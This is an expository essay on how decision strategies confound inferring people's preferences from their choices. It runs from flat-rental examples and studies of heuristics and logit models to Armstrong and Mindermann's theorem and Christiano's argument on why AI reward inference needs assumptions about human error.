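| Situation | Flats | Possible gain | Value of a minute | Weighted adding | Lexicographic |
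|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 4 | 40 | 1 | 28 | 24 |
| Agent on the phone | 4 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Longer list | 8 | 40 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Longer list, more at stake | 8 | 80 | 1 | 56 | 48 |

A person choosing a flat to rent weighs everything about each flat on a quiet evening, but compares only rents when the letting agent is waiting or the list is long. If the flats on the long list differ more in how much they are worth to the person, the person goes back to weighing everything.

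### When each problem needs a different strategy

Simple feedback learning and feature-based learning lead to similar behaviour if all problems are alike. An experimenter has to mix problems that call for different strategies to tell the two kinds of learning apart.

*Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) introduced a test in which the strategies can be observed. In the version that Lieder and Griffiths describe, 100 people learned two methods of sorting numbers: cocktail sort, which is fast when a list is short or nearly in order, and merge sort, which is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After practising on lists of up to 32 numbers, participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists, some twice as long, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They chose merge sort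 for 82% of the long reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so people who had learned only which method was faster on average would have preferred it for the reversed lists too.

This is strong evidence that people can use features to select a method, because the experimenters didn't have to infer the method from a final answer. But they had taught participants both methods and asked them to choose between the two, while someone comparing flats gets no such prompt.

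In another of Lieder and Griffiths's experiments, which comes closer to an ordinary choice, 100 participants played a banker deciding which of two companies should get a loan. They saw three to six ratings of each company, along with how often each kind of rating is right. Take-the-best and weighted adding led to different choices on all 100 problems. Take-the-best was the appropriate strategy for half of the problems and weighted adding for the other half, in random order, so the choices of a person who always used the same strategy would have matched the appropriate strategy only half the time. Participants' choices matched it 76% of the time, rising from 70% in the first ten problems to 80% in the last ten. In simulations, strategy selection learning stayed at chance.

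However, participants may not have switched strategies at all. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a single strategy might succeed on both kinds of problem, and multiplying odds is one that does. Suppose one rating that is right 87% of the time favours company A, and three that are right 63%, 60% and 57% of the time favour B. Weighted adding, as the experimenters defined it, sums the percentages and picks B. Someone who multiplies odds picks A, as take-the-best does, because the 87% rating gives odds of 6.7 to 1 for A, while the other three, if independent, together give only 3.4 to 1 for B. Now suppose a 95% rating favours A, and ratings of 93% and 90% favour B. Multiplying odds gives 19 to 1 for A and about 120 to 1 for B, so the same person picks B, as weighted adding does. An observer who considered only take-the-best and weighted adding would record a switch, although the person used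 the same strategy both times. Participants already did well on the first problem (73%), which fits this explanation but would also fit if they arrived knowing when to use each strategy.

Strategy selection learning, the simpler theory, does better when all problems are of one kind. When Lieder and Griffiths fitted both theories to the data from Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment, its average squared error was less than half that of their own model (0.0018 against 0.0043). They give this result little weight because both fits assume that people have exactly two strategies. Their model reproduces the main shifts in the 1988 experiments, in which people used shortcuts more under time pressure and when probabilities were unequal. Its cost term is less well supported, because it counts only time and leaves out the mental capacity that, according to Bröder and Newell, choosing a strategy takes.

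### Which strategies a person has

All of these selection rules start from a list of strategies that the observer has to supply. Lieder and Griffiths used two strategies for the loans and, for gambles, the ten that Payne and colleagues considered in their 1988 article. If the list leaves out a strategy that the person uses, as it may have with the loans, the observer will attribute the resulting choices to a strategy that is on the list.

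The situation rules out some strategies. For instance, a person cannot use weighted adding to compare flats by size if the advertisements omit the sizes. An observer can also estimate each person's repertoire by finding the set of strategies that best explains their choices, assuming they select sensibly from that set. This kind of model predicts choices better than a model in which each person uses only one strategy, even if that strategy can differ from person to person.

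Another approach is to work out which strategies would be worth having. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes an automated search for strategies that make the best use of limited time and effort when information is hidden behind Mouselab boxes. The search found take-the-best and weighted adding without being given a list of known shortcuts. The paper also compares its predictions with the behaviour of more than 2,300 people. Because these two strategies are efficient, an observer can reasonably include them among those a person might be using, but a particular person may never have learned one of them, or may have kept a worse one out of habit.

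### Stakes

Given a list and a tested selection rule, the observer no longer has to assume that every choice came from weighted adding. They can write the probability of a choice as

P(choice) = Σₛ P(s | f)·P(choice | s, U)

where f stands for the task features and U for the person's utility function. If the features are visible, the observer can work out how likely each strategy is before knowing anything about what the person wants, and then use the choices to learn about U.

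However, the value of computation includes the utility of the outcome, so the first factor should be P(s | f, U). Utility affects both how the person chooses and what they pick. Lieder and Griffiths found that people chose differently when the stakes changed. Their participants had four minutes per round to win as many points as they could from gambles. The participants opened about three payoff boxes when a gamble could bring −1,000 to 1,000 points, but only about 1.5 when the range was −10 to 10. The experimenters could read the stakes from the printed ranges. With flats, the stakes depend on how much the person cares about the differences between them, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

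A second person chooses among the same four flats on a quiet evening. This person ranks them exactly as the first does but cares half as much about every difference, so the possible gain is 20 instead of 40. Weighted adding is now worth 20 − 12 = 8 and the lexicographic strategy 14 − 4 = 10, so the second person uses the lexicographic strategy and takes C, the cheapest flat, while the first weighs everything and takes A. Although the second person cares less about rent than the first does, an observer who sees a short list and no deadline will expect careful weighing from both and conclude that the second person cares a great deal about rent.

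The effort a person makes could help the observer judge how strongly they feel, but it depends only on how much is at stake relative to the value of their time. In the example, weighted adding is the best strategy whenever the possible gain is more than about 27 times the value of a minute, so doubling both leaves the strategy unchanged. A person who compares only rents may be nearly indifferent between the flats or may have something better to do. Lieder and Griffiths showed in another experiment that the value of time matters even when the stakes stay fixed. They first mixed gambles worth up to 10 points with gambles worth up to 100, then replaced the larger ones with gambles that could only lose points. Once the small gambles were the only way to win anything, participants gradually studied them more, opening 6.4 boxes per gamble in the last round compared with 5.0 just after the change.

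A strict deadline can make a person's strategy independent of the stakes. If both people have only five minutes to choose among the four flats, neither can finish weighted adding, which takes twelve, so both compare rents however much they care about the choice. The observer can then be fairly sure of the strategy without knowing the utility function, but learns from the choice of C only that the person ranks rent first.

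## What happens when one utility model is fitted to several strategies

Most observers fit one utility model, usually a logit model, to all the choices they have, without a selection rule. Fitting produces attribute weights whatever strategies people used, so if people did not weigh and add the attributes, the weights partly reflect their strategies rather than their preferences.

### Choosing from larger sets

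Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, asked people to choose apartments from sets of different sizes, used their spoken reports to track their strategies, and fitted logit models to the choices. According to *Observing Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Johnson, Hardie and colleagues, 2006), which draws on this study among others, people often trade attributes off when a set is small and use one attribute to eliminate options when it is large. Johnson and Meyer's fitted weights changed with set size much as they had expected. *How the twain can meet* (Pachur, Suter and Hertwig, 2017) describes the change as a more polarised distribution of weights, in which some attributes seem to matter more and others less.

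Suppose the flat hunter from the earlier examples, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, considers all three attributes when choosing between two flats but takes the cheapest when choosing among ten. With enough choices, the fitted weight on rent will be near 0.5 for the pairs and near 1 for the sets of ten. An observer who pools the two kinds of choice will get a weight in between, which doesn't describe the person in either situation.

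Johnson and colleagues write the utility function that would reproduce such choices as

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + ξ

where ξ is a distortion that depends on the option, the person and the rest of the set. The logit model treats ξ as random error. But when someone takes the cheapest of ten flats, ξ is largest for the cheapest flat, so the error goes together with low rent and inflates the estimated weight on rent.

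A strategy can also produce what looks like a more complicated taste. Suppose someone accepts a flat only if its size and its location both pass a cutoff, and the cutoffs vary a little from day to day. If the chance of passing rises in a straight line with each score, then

P(accept) = (a₀ + a₁x₁)(b₀ + b₁x₂) = a₀b₀ + a₁b₀x₁ + a₀b₁x₂ + a₁b₁x₁x₂

Louviere and Meyer (2012) use this derivation in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices* to show that a utility function with a product term can imitate screening. If a person screens flats using two cutoffs, an observer who finds the product term may wrongly conclude that the person cares more about location when a flat is large.

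Louviere and Meyer also invented 15 pizza customers, each with a fixed rule such as "say yes if price is low and crust is thin". Each customer said yes or no to the same 16 pizzas. A single logit model explained 73% of the variation in how many customers accepted each pizza, and its weights looked sensible. Many analysts would have accepted this model, but its errors still depended systematically on the pizzas' attributes. The customers differed in their rules, but Louviere and Meyer expect that a conference audience would advise them to let tastes vary between customers in the model.

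### Shortcuts described by prospect theory

Researchers can have a computer choose between gambles using a known strategy, then fit a standard model to those choices and see what preferences the fit implies. Pachur and colleagues did this with cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 and which is still a leading description of how people choose between gambles. The theory converts amounts of money into subjective values and probabilities into decision weights. A gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of the same size has the value −λx^α. If α is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion.

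The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ and δ are both 1, w(p) equals p. A lower γ flattens the middle of the curve, so that differences between probabilities matter less. (This γ has nothing to do with the price of time in the previous section.) The number δ raises or lowers the whole curve, and it can differ between gains and losses. A gamble that pays a larger prize x with probability p and otherwise a smaller prize y is worth

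V = w(p)·x^α + (1 − w(p))·y^α

For gains, a low δ therefore indicates caution, because the larger prize gets little weight. For losses, w(p) is the weight on the larger loss, so a high δ indicates caution.

Pachur and colleagues simulated five heuristics on 180 pairs of two-outcome gambles. A third of the pairs involved only gains, a third only losses, and a third both. They then estimated the theory's parameters from the simulated choices, keeping each parameter within its usual limits. The last column shows the share of choices that the fitted theory reproduced. Guessing would reproduce half.

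| Heuristic | What the person compares | γ | δ for gains | δ for losses | α | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Worst outcomes | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4.77 | 0.93 | 91% |
| Maximax | Best outcomes | 0.10 | 4.76 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Priority heuristic | Worst outcomes, then their probabilities if needed | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 73% |
| Least-likely | Probabilities of the worst outcomes | 0.90 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 0.04 | 63% |
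| Most-likely | Most likely outcomes | 0.96 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 59% |

A person who uses minimax ignores probabilities, which the theory represents as low sensitivity to probability. Because this person considers only the smaller prize, the fitted model must give the larger prize almost no weight, however likely that prize is. The curve w(p) must therefore stay close to zero over nearly its whole length, which requires a small δ to keep it low and a small γ to keep it flat. At the estimated values, raising the chance of the larger prize from 10% to 90% raises its weight only from 0.03 to 0.05. With the parameters for the most-likely heuristic, the same change raises it from 0.17 to 0.93.

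Suppose gamble A pays 80 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 10, and gamble B pays 45 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 30. On average A pays 73 and B pays 43.5, but someone using minimax takes B, because 30 is more than 10. With the minimax parameters, the theory values A at about 11 and B at about 24, so it predicts the choice correctly. But it describes the person as extremely averse to risk, when the person may just not have read the probabilities. (Economists dispute how much measured risk aversion is a taste and how much is a reaction to complexity.)

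The loss aversion parameter, λ, is even easier to misread. It was 3.19 for maximax and 2.48 for minimax, although a person using maximax ignores a gamble's possible loss whenever it also offers a gain. The customary limits kept λ between 1 and 5, so only δ could capture this neglect of losses. For an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, the maximax parameters together give the gain nearly seven times the weight of the loss, while the minimax parameters give the loss more than fifty times the weight of the gain. Someone who compared only the two values of λ would wrongly conclude that losses matter more under maximax than under minimax.

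The theory could barely reproduce some heuristics. It can put nearly all the weight on the best outcome or on the worst, but to reproduce the most-likely heuristic it would have to weight the most likely outcome, which is sometimes the best and sometimes the worst. For two-outcome gambles, w(p) would have to jump from 0 to 1 as p passes one half, and no curve with γ at or below 1 is that steep. When Pachur and colleagues allowed γ values up to 3, the fit improved considerably for the most-likely heuristic but only slightly for the least-likely and priority heuristics.

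Mixing two ways of deciding also made the fit worse. Pachur and colleagues built sets of problems in which the priority heuristic made 75%, 50% or 25% of its choices by comparing worst outcomes and the rest by comparing probabilities. The theory reproduced 85%, 71% and 80% of the choices in these sets, so it did worst when each comparison decided half. They infer that it would also fit poorly if choices from several strategies were pooled. An observer can therefore treat a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong, but can't identify the problem from the poor fit alone.

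### Different tastes or different rules

Observers who find that one set of weights doesn't suit everyone usually let the weights vary from person to person. In a mixed logit model, each person's weights are a draw from a distribution, and the observer reads the spread of that distribution as the extent to which tastes differ. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, asked whether some of the spread comes from people following different rules. They divided people into groups that the observer cannot see, each with its own rule:

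P(a person's choices) = Σₘ πₘ·P(a person's choices | rule m)

where πₘ is the estimated share of people who follow rule m. They tried this in four case studies, using three sets of survey data.

In the first study, 1,676 Danish drivers each made eight choices between a faster trip and a cheaper one. About 14% always took the cheaper trip and 6% always took the faster one. A driver who always takes the cheaper trip may be using the lexicographic strategy, or may be weighing time against money but valuing time too little to pay for any of the faster trips. A mixed logit model allows only the second explanation, so it has to include some extremely low and high values of time. When Hess and colleagues added two lexicographic groups, one for cost and one for time, the model assigned about 10% of drivers to them. Among the remaining drivers, the average value of time was 71 kroner an hour, compared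 with 89 in the model without the groups, and the standard deviation was 126 instead of 268.

The table compares mixed logit models with and without an added rule. The relative spread is the standard deviation of what people would pay divided by the average. The log-likelihood, which measures fit, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices together.

| Survey and added rule | Share following the added rule | Gain in log-likelihood | Change in relative spread of tastes |
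|---|---|---|---|
| Danish drivers, lexicographic | 10% | 10 | Time: 3.01 to 1.78 |
| British rail travellers, elimination by aspects | 12% | 96 | Time: 0.95 to 0.88; reserved seat: 1.26 to 1.13 |
| British commuters, avoiding regret | 32% | 181 | Time: 1.13 to 1.07; standing less often: 2.28 to 2.42 |

The version of elimination by aspects in the second row keeps only the best option on the attribute considered, so it is close to a lexicographic strategy in which the order of attributes varies between people. Hess and colleagues tried three other versions, and none improved on the mixed logit model. In the third row, people who avoid regret compare each option with the alternatives they would give up and pick the one they would regret least.

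The remaining case study examined reference points among the same commuters. One group judged times and fares in absolute terms, while the other three compared them with those of the current trip, an acceptable trip and an ideal trip, respectively. Including all four groups raised the log-likelihood by 296 over a model with only the first group. Hess and colleagues did not estimate a version in which tastes also varied, so this case doesn't show how much of the apparent variation in taste reference points could explain.

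Apparent differences in taste thus shrank sharply in one case, modestly in another and inconsistently in a third. The improvement in fit did not indicate the size of this effect, since the smallest gain in fit came with the largest reduction in spread. An observer who allows for different decision rules but not for different tastes can also mistake differences in taste for differences in rule. The model of rail travellers put 29% of them in the elimination group when tastes were not allowed to vary, but only 12% when they were.

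These models also assume that each person follows the same rule throughout the survey. They can separate drivers who always compare prices from drivers who weigh time against money, but they can't identify a driver who switches between the two. Decision rules are only one possible source of false differences in taste. In *Rethinking heterogeneity*, Hess (2012) adds that some people ignore an attribute altogether, so its weight for them is exactly zero, which a smooth distribution of tastes may fail to capture.

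Even simple inconsistency can look like a difference in taste. A logit model estimates each weight multiplied by β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Louviere and Meyer give the example of two people who both weigh quality at 1.5 and price at −0.5. If β is 0.6 for the first person and 1.9 for the second, the estimates are 0.9 and −0.3 for the first and 2.85 and −0.95 for the second, who seems to care roughly three times as much about both quality and price. In one experiment on flights and one on pizzas, differences in consistency explained just over a fifth of the variation between people in the estimated weight of price. Dividing one estimated weight by another removes β, but it doesn't correct for a strategy that ignores price.

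### Predictions and measurement

Defenders of the single model can reply that it still predicts well. Johnson and Meyer expected its predictions to get worse as people turned to elimination, but their data did not support this. Louviere and Meyer cite a 1974 result by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan that explains why other models rarely predict much better than weighted sums. If more of each attribute is always better, and the attributes are not too strongly opposed, an option chosen by a shortcut usually also has a high weighted total. The single model may therefore be enough for someone who wants to predict how many flats of a certain kind will let next month.

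But good predictions don't show that the weights are right. In the study of Danish drivers, adding the lexicographic groups to the model made the whole set of 13,408 choices nearly 30,000 times more probable, but raised the typical probability of a single choice by less than a tenth of one percent. The two models therefore predict almost equally well, yet the estimated standard deviation of the value of time is more than twice as large in one as in the other. The condition about opposed attributes also matters for housing, because cheap flats tend to be small or badly located.

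Pachur and colleagues accept that the fitted parameters partly describe strategies and propose using them to measure how people choose. In related work with Mouselab, a program that records which information people open, participants with a lower γ spent less time looking at probabilities. A researcher can therefore learn something about a person's attention from a low γ, even if the person never computed a decision weight.

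Pachur and colleagues tested the instrument by simulating choices from the five heuristics, reversing some at random, and checking which of the five sets of parameters fitted best. With no reversals, they identified every heuristic correctly. With 5% of choices reversed, they identified each at least 87% of the time. At 8%, they identified maximax in fewer than 1% of cases, nearly always mistaking it for the most-likely heuristic. At 14%, they identified minimax about 1% of the time and otherwise classed its choices as guessing.

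Comparing the heuristics with prospect theory worked much better. It identified the true source of the choices every time, even when a third of the choices were reversed. But it only works if the right strategy is among the candidates. The parameters alone are useful for deciding what to look for, but less reliable for identifying a strategy when people are inconsistent. When Pachur and colleagues modelled real students' choices between money gambles as maximising expected value with some guessing, the median guessing rate was 0.35. Half of all guesses would pick the option with the lower expected value, so guessing would reverse about 17% of choices.

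### When the task changes

A parameter that describes a taste should stay the same when only the task changes, while one that describes a strategy should shift with the strategy. Confusing the two can lead to wrong predictions as well as wrong interpretations. Suppose an observer watches someone choose from long lists and learns a weight near 1 on rent. If the person then chooses between flats A and C on a quiet evening, the observer will predict C, which is cheaper, but the person, now weighing everything, will take A. Johnson and Meyer's apartment weights shifted in this way, so they cannot all have been tastes.

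A fitted parameter can also shift when the strategy stays the same. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2013), in *How Does Prospect Theory Reflect Heuristics’ Probability Sensitivity in Risky Choice?*, simulated the priority heuristic on three sets of 180 problems. When choosing between gains, a person using this heuristic compares the smallest prizes and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise the person compares the probabilities of the smallest prizes. The heuristic never changed, but the fitted γ depended on how often the first comparison settled the choice.

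| Choices settled by the worst outcomes | Estimated γ |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1.00 |

If two groups used this heuristic on different sets of problems, an observer would report that one group was much more sensitive to probability than the other. Suter and colleagues suggest this could explain why the same person sometimes seems sensitive to probability and sometimes doesn't.

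Risk aversion can appear and disappear in the same way. Pachur and colleagues repeated their simulation with gambles in which large amounts were unlikely, as they tend to be outside the laboratory. For the most-likely heuristic, δ for gains fell from 1.72 to 0.27, a change from a roughly neutral attitude to risk to strong risk aversion. The person still looks only at the most likely prize, but that prize is now usually the small one. The least-likely heuristic is a cautious rule, but it looks risk-seeking when gambles have two outcomes, because avoiding the worst prize is then the same as pursuing the best one. Adding a third outcome to each gamble had a similar effect on this heuristic, lowering δ for gains from 2.81 to 0.69.

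A stable parameter doesn't have to be a taste either. When Pachur and colleagues made large amounts unlikely, the parameters fitted to minimax choices hardly moved: γ went from 0.11 to 0.02, and δ for gains from 0.04 to 0.07. Someone who always uses minimax will therefore seem to have a steady and extreme dislike of risk. A shift in a parameter is good evidence that it isn't purely a taste, but stability is weak evidence that it is one, unless the observer has reason to think the new task would have changed the person's strategy.

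Pachur and colleagues also asked 80 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as insomnia or memory loss. Each student then made 44 imaginary choices between medicines that might cause a side effect, and 44 between gambles that might lose the amount of money the student had named for that side effect. The fitted parameters differed between the two sets of choices, although they should have been the same if they measured stable attitudes to risk. The value of γ fell from 0.44 for money to 0.32 for medicines, while δ rose from 1.54 to 4.53. For losses, a higher δ means more caution.

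The parameters for medicines resemble those for minimax, and when Pachur and colleagues sorted the students by strategy, minimax best described 36% of them for medicines and 5% for money. A change of strategy is therefore a plausible explanation for the shift in parameters. But the students may also care more about avoiding the worst outcome when it is an illness than when it is a loss of money, even if the loss equals the price they put on the illness. In that case, part of the shift is a difference in taste.

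## Why choices alone do not separate utility from strategy

More choices of the same kind would not show whether the students changed strategy between money and medicines or cared about different things. An observer who can freely adjust the assumed strategy can make almost any utility function fit the choices.

### A test for candidate utility functions

Let M stand for a menu, meaning the options on offer together with the circumstances of the choice, such as a deadline. Let c(M) be the option the person picks. The person has a utility function U, a list of strategies S, and a selection rule σ that assigns one of those strategies to each menu. Applying strategy s to U on menu M gives an option, s(U, M), so

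c(M) = s(U, M), where s = σ(M)

The observer knows the menus, the choices and perhaps the list S, but doesn't know U or σ. A candidate utility function fits the data if some selection rule would lead a person with that function to make all the observed choices.

The observer can test a candidate utility function one menu at a time. The candidate fits all the data if, for every menu, at least one strategy on the list turns it into the observed choice, even if the strategy differs from menu to menu. Assigning one such strategy to each menu gives a selection rule that reproduces every choice. If some menu has no such strategy, no selection rule can make the candidate fit. A rule built this way may be a patchwork that no real person would follow, but the choices don't exclude it unless the observer has put limits on σ.

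In the earlier example, the person chose flat B over A and flat D over C. Suppose the observer knows that the person uses only weighted adding, equal weighting or the lexicographic strategy. The table shows tests of three sets of weights.

| Weights on rent, size, location | Strategies that pick B over A | Strategies that pick D over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Lexicographic | Equal weighting |
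| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weighted adding, lexicographic | Equal weighting |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | None | All three |

The true weights fit, and so do weights that put nearly all the emphasis on rent. The last set does not, because a person with those weights would pick A under all three strategies. Any set of weights that fits must give rent the largest weight. Even an observer who knew both strategies could learn no more than this from these two choices.

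With a list this short, further choices can narrow the weights. Suppose flat E scores 7 on rent, 3 on size and 9 on location, flat F scores 6, 9 and 3, and the person picks F. Equal weighting favours E (19 to 18), and so does the lexicographic strategy, since rent comes first. Only weighted adding can explain the choice, and it requires

6w₁ + 9w₂ + 3w₃ > 7w₁ + 3w₂ + 9w₃, which simplifies to 6(w₂ − w₃) > w₁.

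So size must matter more than location. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 no longer fit, and the share of possible weightings that fit falls from a third to about a tenth.

If the person may also use elimination by aspects, with cutoffs that can change from one choice to the next, the three choices no longer rule out any weights. Cutoffs of 7 on rent and 4 on size and location lead to B whatever the weights are, a cutoff of 4 on size alone leads to F, and equal weighting already explains D. With this longer list of strategies, a choice between two flats could contradict the observer's model only if the person took a flat that was no better than the other on any attribute. If the list has no limits, it includes strategies that pick those flats too, so every utility function fits every possible set of choices.

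Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, use a similar test and show how much a single assumed process can reveal. In their example, a person sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. The person takes c on Mondays if it is available and otherwise a, but on Fridays takes a if it is available and otherwise c. Suppose the person satisfices with a standard that varies by day, and goes back to the best option if none is good enough. On Mondays the person passes over a and b to take c, so c must be better than both. Without c, the person goes back for a rather than b, so a must be better than b, and only the ranking c, a, b fits. On Fridays the person has a lower standard and stops at a before reaching c.

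### Several preferences instead of several strategies

Ignoring ties, weighted adding, equal weighting and the lexicographic strategy each rank all the flats. A person with one utility function who switches between these strategies therefore makes the same choices as someone who always picks the flat they like best but switches between three sets of preferences. An observer could just as well conclude that the person's tastes depend on the circumstances.

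Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied explanations of this second kind. They consider a person's choices from every possible menu drawn from N options, and look for a set of rankings such that each choice is the best available option on at least one of them. N rankings always work, since each option can have a ranking that puts it first, but N − 1 are enough. Suppose the person does not choose option b from the full menu, and give every other option a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses an option other than b, that option's own ranking explains the choice. If the person chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the missing option's ranking makes b the best of those left.

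Four flats give 11 menus of two or more, and there are 20,736 different ways to choose one flat from each menu. Only 24 of these follow a single ranking, but three rankings are enough to explain any of the 20,736 if the person can switch rankings between menus.

Kalai and colleagues propose using as few rankings as possible, and regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. When there are many options, nearly every possible pattern of choices needs the maximum of N − 1 rankings, where N is the number of options, so finding that two are enough is informative. In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings and a simple rule for when each applies explain these choices. The diner may switch because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen.

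But explaining choices with the fewest possible rankings can misdescribe how a person chooses. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine has one ranking, by price, and an unusual strategy. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining second-best choices among N options takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, so with 16 wines the observer would attribute four rankings to this person. They acknowledge that the method is crude and call for research on "structured" explanations, which would also limit when each ranking applies.

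Errors are a further problem because each one may seem to need its own ranking. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, discusses data on 500 Danish households buying milk, in which five rankings explain every choice but the fifth accounts for only eight households. Penalizing each extra ranking can recover the right number of rankings if errors are rare and the preferences differ enough. The rankings themselves are harder to recover, since most sets of rankings imply the same choices as some other set. The number needed also depends on how the rankings or utility functions combine. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* considers people who weigh several utility functions together in each choice, and finds that, under certain conditions, at most five utility functions are typically needed for each "mistake".

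### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider reward inference without a list of strategies. They describe a person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which combines all the person's strategies, biases and selection rules. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

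Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. This is the same as running the earlier test with an unlimited list of strategies.

Whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the person's choices makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Regret is the gap between the best result the person could have achieved and the result they got. If the assistant must pick one of two flats, the largest regret is 2, when it picks a flat worth −1 and leaves one worth 1. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1, and no other method guarantees less.

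Researchers already knew that rewards are ambiguous even when the planner is known. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a problem shared by economists and AI researchers who infer preferences from sequences of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives its exact form for a person who chooses according to a logit model while looking ahead. Replacing the reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s with

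r(s, a) + Φ(s) − ρ·E[Φ(s′)]

leaves behaviour unchanged for any bounded function Φ. Here s′ is the next situation, and ρ, a number below 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks if it comes one step later. The person gains Φ on being in a situation and pays for the next one in advance, so over time everything cancels except Φ of the starting situation, which no action can affect. If the observer assumes less about the person, less can be inferred. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, an observer who assumes only that the person learns to act well in the long run can infer the preferred action in each situation, but nothing general about how the others compare.

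Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their utility function. Adding environments does not help when the person's decision strategy is unknown, because the observer can explain the behaviour in each new environment by changing the assumed strategy again.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle does not reject a planner that just happens to produce the right behaviour, though it seems that it should. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

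They construct three compatible but implausible pairs. The table applies them to the choices of B over A and D over C. The last two rows use the person's true weighted totals, divided by 10 to keep them between −1 and 1.

| Planner | Reward for B, D (chosen) | Reward for A, C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest reward | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
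| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest reward | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| The person's own | 0.63, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.65 |
| The person's own, reversed | −0.63, −0.60 | −0.75, −0.65 |

With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing but still makes the observed choices. With the greedy planner, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do what they did. With the anti-greedy planner, the person is perfectly irrational and always does what they want least.

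The last row reverses the true explanation in the same way. For any planner p, the reversed planner −p flips the sign of its reward function and then applies p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the reversed reward function flips the sign twice, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The person in this explanation likes expensive, cramped and badly located flats but is so bad at getting them that they make the same choices as the real person. An assistant that accepted this explanation would predict every choice correctly but would search for the flat the real person would like least.

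The proof that these explanations are simple has three steps.

1. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce any of the three strange pairs. For the greedy one, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
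3. Starting from the simplest compatible pair, the observer can thus reach each strange pair by adding only a small amount of code, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest.

Reversing the true pair takes only two minus signs, so it is about as complex as the original.

### What the proof depends on

The first theorem assumes that the planner can be any function. It fails if the planner is limited to the three strategies used for the flats, as the example with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 showed.

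The argument about simplicity also depends on using a reasonable programming language, one that can express steps such as "pick the highest" in a few lines. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation of human behaviour is a single character and every other explanation is very long. The true explanation would then be the simplest, but only because the designer already knew it.

The results also hold only up to a constant, the length of those few extra lines. This constant matters because a typical simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. Two minus signs should add very few bits, so the true explanation can gain only a small advantage over its reverse. For the other three pairs, the result depends on how complex the true explanation is. Armstrong and Mindermann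 argue that it is much more complex, because it must specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the wrong explanations, and even if they are wrong, it does not distinguish the true reward function from its opposite.

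Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time hardly affects the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three strange pairs in their pure form. But an observer could use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

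### Unlimited data and computing

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it far from solved.

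He argues that an AI system that only has to perform as well as a person can copy the person, and that a more accurate model makes a better copy. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. He writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Accuracy cannot help in choosing an error model, because two models can predict the same behaviour but class different parts of it as mistakes. A complete table would show that the flat hunter takes B in a hurry and A on a quiet evening, but not which flat the person would be better off in.

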